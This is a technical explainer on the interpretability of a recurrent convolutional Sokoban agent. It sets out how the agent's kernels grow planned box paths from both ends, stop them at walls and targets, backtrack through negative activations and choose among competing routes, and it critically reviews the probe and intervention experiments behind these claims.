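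The 86.3% for box-movement channels matters more, because these channels also hold moves far in the future. The agent-movement channels score much lower. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because these channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included pushes. The connections between channels make this explanation plausible. For example, the agent-down channel L1H18 copies planned pushes from the box-down channel L1H17, so during a push the box channel can undo an experimenter's change to the agent channel. Scoring the moves without pushes separately would show whether the explanation is right, but the paper does not report such a score.

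The table also has no row for random edits. Bush and colleagues' random probes sometimes sent the agent along the desired route by accident, and a random edit ought to change one move to any of several others more easily than that. Chance is unlikely to account for the 86.3%, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 53.2%.

Changing the next move is weaker evidence of a plan than changing a route, because a plan, unlike a reflex, includes later moves. An experimenter could test for these by marking a different direction at a square that a box will reach in 20 steps, making no further edits, and checking whether the agent makes the marked push when the box gets there. The 10,000 edits do not test this. Experiments on how the network chooses between paths come closer, since removing the kernels through which directions inhibit each other leaves two whole routes active at once.

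Bush and colleagues did change whole routes, but in a different agent. Their agent received a symbolic description of an 8 by 8 board, with seven numbers for each square, instead of a colour image, and trained for 250 million moves instead of about 2 billion. The two agents have the same design, and the probes found similar plans in both, so it would be odd if only one used its plan. Still, there is less evidence that FAR.AI's network follows an edited plan over many moves, and it comes mainly from the cases in which the 2024 team held the network to one of two equal plans.

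### Did the probes find only correlations?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes found "a predictive, not causal representation". They think the probes' intervention scores were lower because the probes gave weight to both the path channels and channels that merely correlate with them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a probe gives a weight of 1 to a path channel and 1 to another channel that tends to be active at the same time but has no effect on the move. The smallest edit that raises the probe's score by 2 adds 1 to each channel, so half of the change is wasted. An experimenter who knew which channel mattered could have put all of the change there. A larger edit partly compensates, and the 2024 team searched for the best strength, but they found that very strong edits made the agent act at random.

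For boxes, however, the channels score only slightly higher than the probe (86.3% against 82.5%), and the margins of error overlap. The tests also differed, since the 2024 team used hard levels and did not count moves that led to an obvious deadlock, while the later paper describes its levels only as Boxoban levels (its default is the medium set) and mentions no such exclusion. Redirecting a box in 82.5% of cases, even in the best case, shows that the probe identifies something causal. The claim is more convincing for the agent's moves, where the channels score 53.2% and the probe 20.7%.

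Taufeeque and colleagues do not break down the probes' weights by channel, so it is unclear how much weight went to channels with no effect. Some of it might have gone there because many channels are shifted relative to the board. The 2024 probes read from a single position, but according to the later paper's table of shifts, only four of the twenty box-movement channels line up with the board, two for down and two for right. A probe predicting a push up or left could not read that direction's box-movement channels at the right square, so it would have had to rely on other channels that carried related information. Retraining the probes with the shifts corrected, and testing them on the same moves as the channels, would show whether the fault lies in probing itself or in the positions these probes read from.

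## How does a path begin and grow?

The network starts each path from both ends, marking a few squares in front of each box and a few behind each target. With every layer update, the marks spread to neighbouring squares until a chain from a box meets one from a target.

Bush and colleagues saw this pattern before anyone had traced it in the weights. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they used probes to draw the planned box pushes at each tick of a level's first two steps, or at each of its first six steps. In one level, a row of arrows grew forward from the bottom-right box until it met a partial route attached to the top-right target. In another, a route grew backward from the lower-right target to the lower-right box between the first and fifth ticks. Often several routes grew in the same tick.

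The drawings also suggest that growth needs little besides boxes and targets. Connected routes formed on boards with five or six boxes, although the agent had trained only on boards with four. They even formed on boards that had no agent on them. (On some of these, the finished plan later vanished, which Bush and colleagues call an unexplained curiosity.)

The team designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and the paper gives five examples of each pattern, so this evidence is qualitative. Probes can also make a route appear to grow when nothing is spreading. If a complete but faint route were there from the first tick, strongest at its ends, and then became stronger everywhere, its squares would cross the probe's threshold one after another. To rule this out, researchers have to show that a mark on one square produces a mark on the next. Taufeeque and colleagues looked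 for that in the kernels of the FAR.AI network.

### The first marks

The encoder makes the first marks. Its 32 output channels are hard to interpret individually because training could have mixed them in any proportion, with later kernels undoing the mixing. Taufeeque and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing the image's combined effect on each gate. They could do this because the encoder has no nonlinearity, so its kernels combine with a gate's kernel into the single 9 by 9 kernel mentioned earlier.

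To see where the 9 comes from, follow one gate value back to the image. The gate's kernel is 3 squares wide, so it reads three neighbouring squares of the encoder's output. Each of those depends on a window 4 squares wide in the layer before. The three windows overlap, and together they cover 6 squares. The same reasoning applied to the first encoder layer gives 9. In general, kernels that are *a* and *b* squares wide combine into one that is *a* + *b* − 1 wide:

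```
two encoder layers:      4 + 4 − 1 = 7
with the gate kernel:    7 + 3 − 1 = 9
```

With x for the image, e for the encoder's output, and W_E1, b_E1, W_E2 and b_E2 for the weights and constants of the two encoder layers, the combined kernel and its constant are:

```
W_combined = W_gate ∗ W_E2 ∗ W_E1
b_combined = W_gate ∗ (b_E2 + W_E2 ∗ b_E1)

W_gate ∗ e = W_combined ∗ x + b_combined
```

The last line is exact except near the edge of the board, where the kernels extend past it. On a 10 by 10 board, this affects a large share of the squares. For each channel of each gate, the combined kernel has 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 weights, few enough to draw as a small colour picture. The colours have a direct meaning because the image of the board shows the agent in green, boxes in brown and targets in red. Blue is high only on empty squares.

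Taufeeque and colleagues drew these pictures for the *o* gate of one layer 0 box-movement channel in each direction. The kernels respond to a box or the agent a few squares back, and to a target a few squares ahead. In a box-right channel, for instance, a kernel needs brown-detecting weights to the left of its centre to mark the squares to the right of a box, and red-detecting weights to the right of its centre to mark the squares to the left of a target. This produces a short forward chain starting at each box and a short backward chain ending at each target.

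The plotted channel for "right", L0H17, is an exception. Its *o*-gate kernel marks only the squares that the box and the agent occupy, so the backward half of a rightward path must start in another gate or channel.

The encoder doesn't check whether the route is clear. It is a linear map, so each pixel adds its own contribution to the total, whatever the other pixels are. A target three squares ahead adds the same amount whether the squares in between are floor or wall. A wall can subtract its own amount, but it can't block the target's contribution. So the first marks are a guess based on where things are, and later computation has to correct it.

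The encoder also keeps renewing the marks. Its output enters the gates in all nine layer updates of every step, so as long as the box and the target don't move, the image keeps providing input at the same ends of the path.

### One square further

The rest of the path comes from the recurrent kernels, through which the path channels influence themselves and one another. Taufeeque and colleagues call the relevant ones plan extension kernels and divide them into two types.

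Linear plan extension kernels continue a path in a straight line. If a box-right channel is active at a square, the forward version activates it one square to the right, and the backward version activates it one square to the left. The forward version extends paths from boxes, and the backward version extends them from targets.

Turn plan extension kernels pass activation from one direction's channels to another's. One kernel handles both the forward and the backward turn. In the diagram, X marks a square that is active in the right channel, and + marks where each kernel adds activation.

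```
 right to right,      right to right,      right to up
 forward              backward             (turn)

   .  .  .              .  .  .              .  .  .
   .  X  +              +  X  .              .  X  +
   .  .  .              .  .  .              .  +  .
```

A forward turn adds a mark that continues the path. For example, a box pushed right from X lands on the square to the right of X, and the next push could take it up from there. A backward turn adds a mark that leads into the path. A box pushed up from the square below X lands on X, where the existing mark takes it right. These are positions on the board, and the network's weights are at different positions in the kernel to allow for the channels' shifts.

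A convolution applies the same weights at every square, so the turn kernel acts all along a path, not only at its end. Along a rightward path, it adds "up" marks on the path's squares and on the squares below them, and most of these marks don't lead to a useful path. They do little harm because the linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels. On a square straight ahead, the "right" signal starts out stronger than the "up" signal, and the two directions then compete for the square. If a wall stands beyond that square, negative signals cancel "right", and the weaker turn marks no longer face stronger competition. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, this is how the weights encode a preference for turning only when a path can't continue straight.

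### Meeting in the middle

A hypothetical corridor illustrates what the network gains by growing paths from both ends. The box is on square 1 and the target is on square 7, so the agent has to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. Suppose the encoder marks only one square at each end, and each update adds one square to each chain.

```
square             1   2   3   4   5   6   7
start              →   .   .   .   .   →   T
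after 1 update     →   →   .   .   →   →   T
after 2 updates    →   →   →   →   →   →   T
```

The two chains join after two updates. A forward chain alone would need five, because it would add squares 2 to 6 one at a time. Both chains are in the channel for "right", so they form one path once there is no gap between them, without a separate operation to join them.

Six pushes is also the longest straight run on a Boxoban board, since the agent needs one of the eight playable squares in a row or column to stand behind the box. The combined kernels reach four squares in each direction, so in principle the encoder could mark a whole run like this without the recurrent kernels. Extension matters more for routes with corners.

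A route with one corner is still fairly easy to form. In the earlier example, the box went down twice and then right twice. A forward chain in the down channel starts at the box, a backward chain in the right channel starts at the target, and both only have to continue straight until they meet at the corner. The other route, right twice and then down twice, forms in the same way. This fits what Taufeeque and colleagues saw in their level with two equally good routes. Both routes were already visible at the second tick of the first step, which they attribute to the encoder, and the paths continued to extend for six more ticks.

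When a path has two corners, its middle leg touches neither the box nor the target. The encoder's straight-line marks would start this leg only by accident, so it depends on the turn kernels. Winding routes should therefore take longer to form than straight ones of the same length, because turns are weaker and fewer squares are marked at the start.

Planning for several boxes takes no extra time, because the network extends the chains from all four boxes and all four targets in each update. Bush and colleagues point out that standard planning algorithms instead extend one possibility at a time.

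### How fast paths grow

If paths grow square by square, longer ones should take more time. Bush and colleagues tested this without relying on their probes. They used corridor levels like those described earlier, in which the agent cuts itself off if it pushes the nearest box straight onto its target. They ran the agent on 80 levels of each corridor length and counted how many thinking steps it needed to solve at least half of the levels at each length.

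| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

(The paper's text gives the second length as 4 when it lists the results, but the levels it describes have corridors of length 6.)

The probes suggest that thinking steps help by giving the agent's planned path time to grow. In examples with the longest corridor, the path grew backward from the far end during these steps. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the nearby box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way. Without thinking steps, the agent had to act before the path got that far.

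The agent needs about one more step, or three ticks, for every four squares added to the corridor. In three ticks, a single layer adding one square per tick would cover three squares, while three layers passing the path along perfectly would cover nine. The measured rate is closer to the single layer's. This estimate is rough because time is counted in whole steps and the agent may need some time to change its plan after the path reaches the entrance.

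The closest comparable observation for the FAR.AI network comes from the 20 by 20 board described earlier, where marks spread 7 to 10 squares within four steps, or perhaps four ticks. At four squares per step, a path would cover that distance in about two steps, or sooner with a head start from the encoder. The two networks were trained separately, so their speeds may differ, but both observations fit growth of a square or more per tick.

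The agent's own path grows in a similar way. The agent-movement channels have their own linear kernels, which extend paths forward and backward until they reach a square occupied by a box or the agent. During pushes, these channels can copy the route from the box-movement channels. Between pushes, no box is moving, so they must compute the agent's route to the next box.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that paths tend to extend towards boxes and targets, but only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. They don't know why. A fixed set of kernels alone would extend a path from a box equally readily towards a target or away from it. The encoder can't be the whole explanation either, since its kernels reach only about four squares. Their notes on individual channels describe L0H15, a combined path channel, as "searchy", with a positive field around the target. Such a field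 could favour growth towards the target, but the note doesn't establish that it does.

### Where a path stops

The linear kernels alone would extend a path past the points where it should stop. In the corridor, the forward kernel copies the mark on square 6 onto square 7, where the mark would mean pushing the box off the target again. The backward kernel copies the mark on square 1 to the square behind the box.

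The network stops this by subtraction. Taufeeque and colleagues show it for the box-right channel L1H13, which receives the path from L0H17, a box-right channel in the layer below. In a level where the path in L0H17 had settled, they split the summed input to L1H13's *o* gate by source. The kernels from L0H17 added positive values along the path and beyond both ends. The encoder and the target channels of layer 0 added negative values at the ends, which counteracted the spillover.

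In a made-up example, the kernels add 0.6 at the target's square, the encoder subtracts 0.4 and the target channels subtract 0.3, for a total of −0.1. The *o* gate multiplies the layer's output, so a value this close to zero leaves the square almost blank.

The paper is slightly inconsistent about the other end of the path. In the caption, the path spills onto the box's square, but in the main text, paths must stop at squares next to boxes. The main text fits the arrow picture better, because the box's square has to keep its mark for the first push to happen. The difference may come from the channels' shifts.

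Walls can stop a path in the same way, through negative contributions from the encoder or from channels that represent fixed features of the board. In each case the kernels keep extending the path, and a stop signal must be strong enough to cancel the extension. This is less reliable than a rule that forbids a path from entering a square, since too weak a signal would let some of the path through. However, activations in the hidden state always lie between −1 and 1, which limits how much can spill over, and training can make the stop signals large enough to match that limit. If they are larger than necessary, the square's activation becomes negative, and the same kernels can carry that negative activation back along the path and weaken it.

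### The average kernel and the single kernel

The patterns in the diagrams above come from averages, and individual kernels are much messier. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped the kernels that connect channels for the same direction and averaged their weights. The averages were high in the direction of extension and near zero elsewhere.

There are many plan extension kernels because each pair of channels has a separate kernel for each of the four gates. Layers 0 and 1 have three box-down channels each, which makes 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 kernels just for passing "down" from layer 0 to layer 1. The appendix shows the box-down kernels individually, lined up to correct for the channels' shifts. According to the captions, many of them have the ideal pattern, "but in most we do not" see it.

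Irregularities in individual kernels are a weakness in this account, but a limited one, because a gate first adds up the contributions of all its input channels. When three box-down channels mark the same path, the gate responds to the sum of their three kernels, and irregularities in one can cancel those in another. This sum is therefore closer to what the network uses than any single kernel is.

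But the published averages also combine kernels that lead to different output channels and different gates, and the network never adds those together. The *i* and *o* gates, for example, affect the output through multiplication. An average across them could look clean even if no gate received a clean signal. A more convincing picture would sum the kernels from all channels that carry the same direction, for one gate of one channel at a time. The breakdown of L1H13's *o* gate comes close, since it shows a real gate receiving an extended path from one input channel, but it covers a single connection in one level.

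Reading the weights still answers the doubt about the probes. On every board, a kernel with a large weight beside its centre makes activation on one square add to the activation of its neighbour. Such kernels would be unnecessary if a path became stronger everywhere at once. Scaling up the recurrent kernels also provides some evidence, because it makes paths extend further on boards larger than those in training. However, that experiment changed all the recurrent kernels together, not only those that extend paths.

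### Which rules of the game are in the kernels?

In classical planning, a transition model is the part of the program that predicts the result of an action. Given a Sokoban board and the move "right", it returns the board after that move. DRC(3,3) was never given such a model, but Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the plan extension kernels play a similar role. In the abstract of the published version, they describe the kernels between path channels more modestly, as encoding "the change in position".

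That description is accurate for a single box. The forward kernel for "right" encodes that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right, where the next push has to start. The backward kernel encodes the same fact in reverse, and the turn kernels encode that the next push may go in a different direction. Together with the stop signals, the kernels strongly bias growth towards moves that the game allows.

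A full transition model of Sokoban would update the whole board, whereas the network extends each box's path separately and has no single representation of the board after, say, ten moves. If two boxes need the same square at different times, the extension kernels do not detect the conflict.

The kernels also don't depend on the agent's position. The turn kernel adds an "up" mark to a rightward path whether or not the agent can reach the square below the box. We would therefore expect the network to draw some routes at first that look short and connected but that the agent cannot carry out.

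Bush and colleagues found such routes in their agent. In one level, the agent initially planned to push a box up through a corridor, although it could not get underneath the box at the entrance. Over the next few steps, a longer route around the corridor replaced the original one.

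## How is a path abandoned when it meets a wall?

The network abandons a path using the same kernels that extend it. A plan extension kernel only multiplies and adds, so it passes on negative values as well as positive ones. When the end of a growing path reaches an obstacle, the activation there turns negative. The kernels then carry this negative value back along the path, weakening the path and letting another branch replace it. In the abstract of the published paper, Taufeeque and colleagues call this "a form of backtracking", after the classical technique of returning to an earlier choice when a path fails.

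### How the negative value spreads

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a path of "right" marks has grown leftwards from a target until it reached a wall. Its last four squares, a to d from left to right, each hold 0.8. The wall square turns to −0.8 and stays there, while the rest of the path keeps d at 0.8. At every update, a, b and c each take half the value of their left neighbour (through the forward kernel) plus half the value of their right neighbour (through the backward kernel). The real layers are not linear.

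```
                  wall     a      b      c      d
start             −0.8    0.8    0.8    0.8    0.8
after 1 update    −0.8    0.0    0.8    0.8    0.8
after 2 updates   −0.8    0.0    0.4    0.8    0.8
after 3 updates   −0.8   −0.2    0.4    0.6    0.8
```

The weakening spreads one square further from the wall at each update, just as the path grew. It also fades with distance, because every square still gets positive support from the target's side. If the updates continued, the values would settle at −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The network can therefore change its plan without the dead end disappearing completely, because the failed branch only has to become weaker than the competing branch where the two separate.

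### Search order and travel order

In the example, the forward kernel carried the negative value away from the wall. This follows from how the path grew, although forward may seem the wrong direction for backtracking.

A forward chain grows in the order in which the box would visit its squares. If the chain hits a wall, the dead end is at the end of the box's route, and the backward kernel carries the negative value back towards the box. A backward chain grows in the opposite order, so its dead end is the square the box would visit first. To undo this search, the forward kernel carries the negative value in the direction the box would travel.

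The paper uses "backward" in two senses. In the kernels' names, it means against the box's direction of travel. In the appendix, which describes a negative value moving "backward along the explored path" through the forward kernel, it means back through the search. The appendix is therefore consistent with the main text, which assigns negative values at the end of a path to the backward kernel.

### A dead end on a 20 by 20 board

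The appendix follows one such case on a 20 by 20 board, with three places marked D1, D2 and D3. The sketch below shows only the order of the turns, without the real distances. T is the target, D3 is a wall square, and the box is somewhere to the left.

```
     order of search            direction of the box

     D3 ←  ←  ←  D2             D3 →  →  →  D2
                 ↑                          ↓
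        ←  ←  ←  D1                →  →  →  D1
                 ↑                          ↓
                 T                          T
```

At step 1, tick 0, one chain is already growing from the box and another from the target. The chain from the target moves up the board in the box-down channels. At D1 it can continue up or turn left, and a left turn would put it in the box-right channels. The linear kernels outweigh the turn kernels, so the box-down channels are far more active than the box-right channels and the chain continues up to D2.

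A wall stops the backward chain there, and the chain turns and continues in the box-right channel L2H9 until it hits another wall at D3. ("Turns right" in the appendix must refer to the channel's name, since a backward chain of rightward pushes grows to the left.) By step 5, tick 1, L2H9 is strongly negative at D3, and the negative value spreads back towards D2. Support for "down" at D1 then falls, and the branch to the left becomes active and grows until it joins the chain from the box. In the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, the corrected plan appears at step 9, tick 1, twelve ticks after the picture of the dead end, so the network had to choose four moves before the plan was corrected.

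The negative value at D3 comes from the *o* gate. Both *i* and *o* help to extend a path in L2H9, but *o* is also strongly negative on wall squares. In the simplified formula for a layer's output, *o* multiplies a term that depends on *i* and *j*. If we leave out the constant μ and the arriving path makes *i* · *j* equal to 0.7, the output is about 0.48 when *o* is 0.8 and about −0.48 when *o* is −0.8. If no path has arrived and *i* · *j* is zero, the output is zero whatever *o* is. On this reading, the path's arrival produces the negative value, so the wall square doesn't have to be marked negative in advance.

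It is harder to explain how the negative value gets from D3 to D1. The *i* and *o* gates both read the neighbouring squares, and if both turned negative, their product would be positive again. The *j* gate should limit this, since negative input closes it and shrinks the product, but the paper doesn't break down the squares between D3 and D2 by gate. The signal also has to cross from the box-right channels to the box-down channels at D2. The turn kernels could carry it, and the forward kernel for "down" could then take it to D1. The published pictures of the dead end show only L2H9 and its gates, so this part of the route is an inference from the kernels.

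The wall at D2 blocked the upward path, so it should also have sent a negative value down towards D1, yet the branch survived until the chain reached D3. This may be because the turn at D2 gave the branch a new source of positive activation, which it lost when the leg to D3 failed.

It is also not obvious why the two branches at D1 compete. A box coming from above and a box coming from the left would both be pushed down from D1, and the marks that bring them there are on different squares, so the two branches could coexist if the marks are read strictly as arrows. Inhibition between directions at a single square therefore doesn't fully explain why one branch held back the other, though a 3 by 3 kernel could also inhibit neighbouring squares.

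### Making the wall positive

To test whether the negative value causes the change of plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations of L2H9 on the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values, so that −0.6, for example, became +0.6. With this change, the network no longer backtracked. At step 9, tick 1, when the unedited network had found the valid route, the edited network's plan ran through the wall.

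Changing the sign of L2H9, only one of six box-right channels, at a few squares was enough to change the whole route, so the sign at the wall clearly matters. But the edit both removes a negative value and adds a positive one, which the kernels can extend like any other part of a path. Either change could have caused the plan through the wall.

Setting the wall squares to zero would help to separate the two explanations. In the made-up example, square a would fall to 0.4 after one update with the wall at zero, compared with 0 with the wall at −0.8 and 0.8 with it at +0.8. If the real network still abandoned the branch with the wall at zero, a lack of support would be enough to end a path. If the branch stayed, the network would need the negative value to remove it. The paper does not report this version of the test.

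### The test on 512 levels

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the edit on transitions from 512 levels, because they couldn't tell how often the mechanism works from one level chosen to show backtracking. They looked for squares where a plan's activation fell by more than half in a single step, after a neighbouring square's activation had been negative in the same path channel. They then made the neighbour's activation positive and counted the edit as a success if the planned square's activation no longer fell.

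| Channels | Loss of activation prevented (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Long-term | 85.1% ± 5.0 |
| Short-term | 48.9% ± 3.3 |

The negative neighbour therefore accounts for most of these sudden losses in long-term channels, but about half of those in short-term channels happened anyway. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the gap to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, which include helping one direction suppress another and helping the network avoid getting boxes stuck. Plans for the distant future are less involved in those processes, so a negative value in a long-term channel is more likely to indicate backtracking. The researchers expect that filtering out the other cases would raise the short-term figure, but they do not report a filtered test.

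Completed moves may also have lowered the short-term figure. When the agent or a box moves, the new image reaches the network at the first tick of the next step. Some of the encoder's combined kernels respond to the agent or box with the opposite sign to the plan, which deletes the move just made. The mark for a completed push would therefore disappear regardless of what was in the neighbouring square. It is unclear from the description of the test whether such moves were excluded.

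If the margins are ordinary confidence intervals for a proportion, there were roughly 200 long-term cases and 900 short-term ones, so the short-term result affects the overall rate more than the long-term 85.1% does. Across both groups, the edit would then have prevented the loss in about 55% of cases.

Even the higher figure may overstate the effect of the negative value. The edit makes the neighbour positive, and a positive neighbour supports a planned square through the extension kernels, so some successes would be likely even if the original negative value had done little. The paper does not compare this edit with setting the neighbour to zero. The test also covers only one step and two adjacent squares, and the negative neighbour need not be a wall. The results support the claim that negative values weaken the path beside them, but the evidence that a whole branch is replaced by another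 comes from the single case on the 20 by 20 board.

### Compared with a textbook search

A standard depth-first search follows one route until it fails and keeps a list of the places where it had a choice. On the same board, it would store D1 and record that "left" was untried, then go up to D2 and left to D3. Finding no way forward, it would return to D2, find no other option, and return to D1 to try "left". Returning takes almost no time, however long the dead end, because the program looks up the stored position.

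Nobody has found such a list in DRC(3,3). The untried branch at D1 is available because the turn kernel adds weak activation there at every update while the path below D1 remains. The return is gradual because the negative value crosses the dead end one square at a time. If it fades too much on the way, the wrong branch remains stronger, so long dead ends should be harder to escape than short ones.

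The negative value must also stay in place after the network changes its plan. A depth-first search never retries a failed branch, but the network's linear kernels act at every update and would start to draw the same branch again if the marks beyond D1 only returned to zero. The wall appears in every new image, so the *o* gate can keep renewing the negative value for as long as the path runs into the wall.

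*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes something similar in a simpler network, from an earlier experiment at FAR.AI. In February 2023, a researcher trained a recurrent convolutional network to mark the path between two points in 9 by 9 mazes, then ran it on a 33 by 33 maze. Its output over 40 iterations suggests that it gives dead ends negative values and the two endpoints positive ones, and that both spread through the corridors. At a junction, the spread stops until only one corridor is still undecided. The junction then turns positive if any of the values that have reached it is positive, and negative otherwise. This matches dead-end filling, a known maze-solving method. The evidence is weaker than for the Sokoban network because it comes from the output on one maze, not from the weights.

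The maze network appears to start ruling out paths from every dead end at once, before any path has reached it. This works because its mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two points, and that route can't include a dead-end corridor unless it starts or ends there. In Sokoban, a route can also fail when no wall blocks the box. Bush and colleagues' agent, for example, gave up a corridor route because it couldn't get behind the box. In such cases, a negative value would have to come from something that represents where the agent can go, and neither team has traced a negative value to such a source.

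## How does one of several competing paths win?

On each square, the short-term channels for different directions weaken one another, and the strongest soon suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. The network needs a mechanism like this because the extension kernels often produce several routes for the same box, and a box can leave a square in only one direction at a time.

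### How one direction holds back another

The inhibition comes from the kernels that connect the path channels. In the published averages, each direction's channels have positive weights to channels for the same direction and negative weights to channels for the others. An active "right" mark on a square therefore adds to "right" there at the next update and subtracts from "up", "down" and "left". Individual connections may differ from these averages, as with the extension kernels.

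Taufeeque and colleagues traced one case of this through the gates of L1H17, a short-term box-down channel that reads from L0H9, a short-term box-right channel. They selected squares from which a box would be pushed right and a box would later be pushed down, then averaged each channel's contribution to L1H17's gates. Before the push to the right, the long-term channel L0H14 already contributed a "down" signal to the *o* gate. However, L0H9 made a large negative contribution to the *j* gate, which controls how much new content enters the cell state. This kept *j* nearly closed and L1H17 inactive. After the push, the mark in L0H9 disappeared, *j* opened, and L1H17 became active.

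Closing the *j* gate works whether a channel marks planned pushes with positive numbers or, like L1H17, with negative ones, because it moves the channel's output towards zero in both cases.

L0H14 could hold the later push throughout because long-term channels are not part of this competition. The inhibition stops when the earlier push ends, so the two pushes happen in the right order without the network counting the steps between them.

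### From a small lead to a full one

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the subtraction followed by a sigmoid as an approximate argmax, a function that picks out the largest of several numbers. A sigmoid acts like a switch when its input is far from zero, giving 0.98 for an input of 4 and 0.02 for −4. A small lead produces a much smaller difference. If "down" leads "right" by 0.05 and the weights multiply this lead by 4, the two gates receive 0.2 and −0.2 and open to 0.55 and 0.45. One such update doesn't decide between the paths, but each update starts from the result of the last one, so the lead can grow.

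An invented example shows how. Let x be the strength of "down" on the box's square and y the strength of "right". Each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the other, and both values have to stay between 0 and 1:

```
x_new = 1.2x − 0.4y
y_new = 1.2y − 0.4x
```

The table starts "down" at 0.50 and "right" at 0.45. The last two columns show the same start without the 0.4 terms.

| Update | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
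|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first both directions get weaker, because each loses more to the other than it gains from itself. "Right" falls faster and reaches zero at the fifth update. "Down" is then no longer inhibited and grows to its limit. Without inhibition, both directions would reach 1 and the network would have no basis for choosing between them.

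The lead grows quickly because each update multiplies the gap between x and y by 1.6 and their sum by 0.8. "Right" reaches zero once the gap is larger than the sum. If "right" started at 0.49, the initial lead would be a fifth as large, but "right" would reach zero at the seventh update, only two updates later. If the two values started equal, they would shrink together and neither direction would win.

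The losing direction can never recover in this example, but in the network it keeps receiving input from the image and the neighbouring squares. It can therefore return if the winning direction weakens, for instance because its path has run into a wall.

### Two equal routes, tick by tick

The competition is clearest in the level with two equally good routes, where a box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Taufeeque and colleagues followed it in L1H17 and the box-right channel L1H13. At step 0, tick 1, the second tick after the level appears, both routes are visible and the two directions are about equally strong on the box's square. Four ticks later, at step 1, tick 2, one direction has won on that square, and according to their slides it is "down".

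The agent must make its first move after step 0, tick 2, before the network has chosen a route. This does no harm if the agent still has to walk to the box. If it starts next to the box, it may make its first push while both directions are still strong. A thinking step or a pacing loop would give the competition time to finish.

Winning on the box's square does not by itself remove the rest of the losing route, because no rival direction is active on the squares that only the losing route uses. Yet Taufeeque and colleagues saw the losing route become inactive during steps 1 and 2. The extension kernels probably spread the suppression along the route. Once "right" is weak on the box's square, the forward kernel stops supporting it on the next square, and a negative value could spread from there as it does from a wall.

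In their 2024 work with probes, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network held several plans at once or had a mechanism for deciding between them. They did see it change plans. In one level, the box probe first predicted that the fourth box would go down and right, and later predicted a different route. But the probes' data left out the first five steps of every level, so they could easily have missed competition as early as that on the level with equal routes, which was over by step 2.

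### Why "down" wins the tie

When a level has equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues point to the weights with which each direction reinforces itself as the tie-breaker. These weights are larger on average for "down" than for "right".

In the invented example, a small difference of this kind is enough to break a tie. If "down" reinforces itself by 1.25 instead of 1.2 and both directions start at 0.50, "right" reaches zero at the sixth update. To win, "right" would have to start more than 6% stronger than "down". A bias of this size would therefore decide the outcome when the two directions start at nearly equal strength, and have little influence otherwise.

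This explanation comes from reading the weights, and the paper reports no test of it. One test would be to reflect the level across its diagonal, which swaps the two routes. If the bias breaks the tie, the network should choose "down" again. Another test would be to make the two self-reinforcing weights equal and see whether the network chooses differently or takes longer to choose.

### Removing the kernels between the two directions

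The researchers tested the inhibition on the same level by setting the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active (last two columns of the table). On this level at least, the choice between them depends on those kernels.

The edit removed more than the inhibition, however, because paths also turn corners through the kernels between directions. Combining the two descriptions gives this idealised kernel from "right" to "down", where the centre is a square that is active in the right channel:

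```
   .  +  .
   .  −  +
   .  .  .
```

The minus sign marks the inhibition on the square itself, and the plus signs mark the backward and forward turns. Setting the whole kernel to zero removes the inhibition and both turns.

The missing turns are unlikely to explain the result. Each route has only one corner, so it can form without the turn weights, and removing positive weights should not strengthen the losing route. Still, setting only the central weight to zero would be a cleaner test. The network could still turn, so the researchers could also run it on ordinary levels.

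The researchers built this level to produce a tie, so a test on ordinary levels matters. They don't report how often two directions remain active on a box's square without the kernels, or how many levels the network then fails. The averages for L1H17 cover many squares, but they show only that "right" makes a negative contribution while "down" is inactive, not what would happen without that contribution.

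### What gives a route the lead

Most competing routes differ in length, and the shorter one usually wins. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to speed. The two chains of a shorter route usually meet first. At the pace of the corridor example, a route of 7 pushes is complete after three updates, and a route of 13 after six. Once a route is complete, its activations become stronger and it suppresses the box's other routes. The extra strength probably comes from each square now receiving support from both the box's end and the target's end.

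In normal play it is hard to tell whether the network prefers short routes or routes it finishes planning early, since short routes are usually finished first. To separate the two, the researchers built a level with one short route and one long route. They started the network with a hidden state that already contained most of both routes, and varied how many squares were missing.

| Missing from the 13-push route | Missing from the 7-push route | Winner |
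|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13-push route |
| 3 | 2 | 7-push route |

In the first run, both paths reached the target and the longer one won. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that it won because the linear kernels brought it to the target with a higher activation. In the second run, the longer path was one square further from completion and lost. They conclude that the network favours a valid plan that is closer to the target over a shorter one.

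The board and the routes were the same in both runs, and one missing square reversed the result. The second run is also evidence against the simpler idea that the route with more marks wins, because the longer route had ten marks to the shorter one's five and still lost. But this is again a single constructed level, and the starting state is artificial. The network would normally have completed the shorter route long before it had drawn eleven squares of the longer one. The paper gives no success rate for the same test on other levels.

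The rewards in training may explain why the network never learned to compare route lengths. Six extra pushes reduce the total reward far less than failing to finish a level does. Finding some complete route quickly therefore matters much more than choosing carefully between two that both work, particularly if the quick method usually picks the shorter one.

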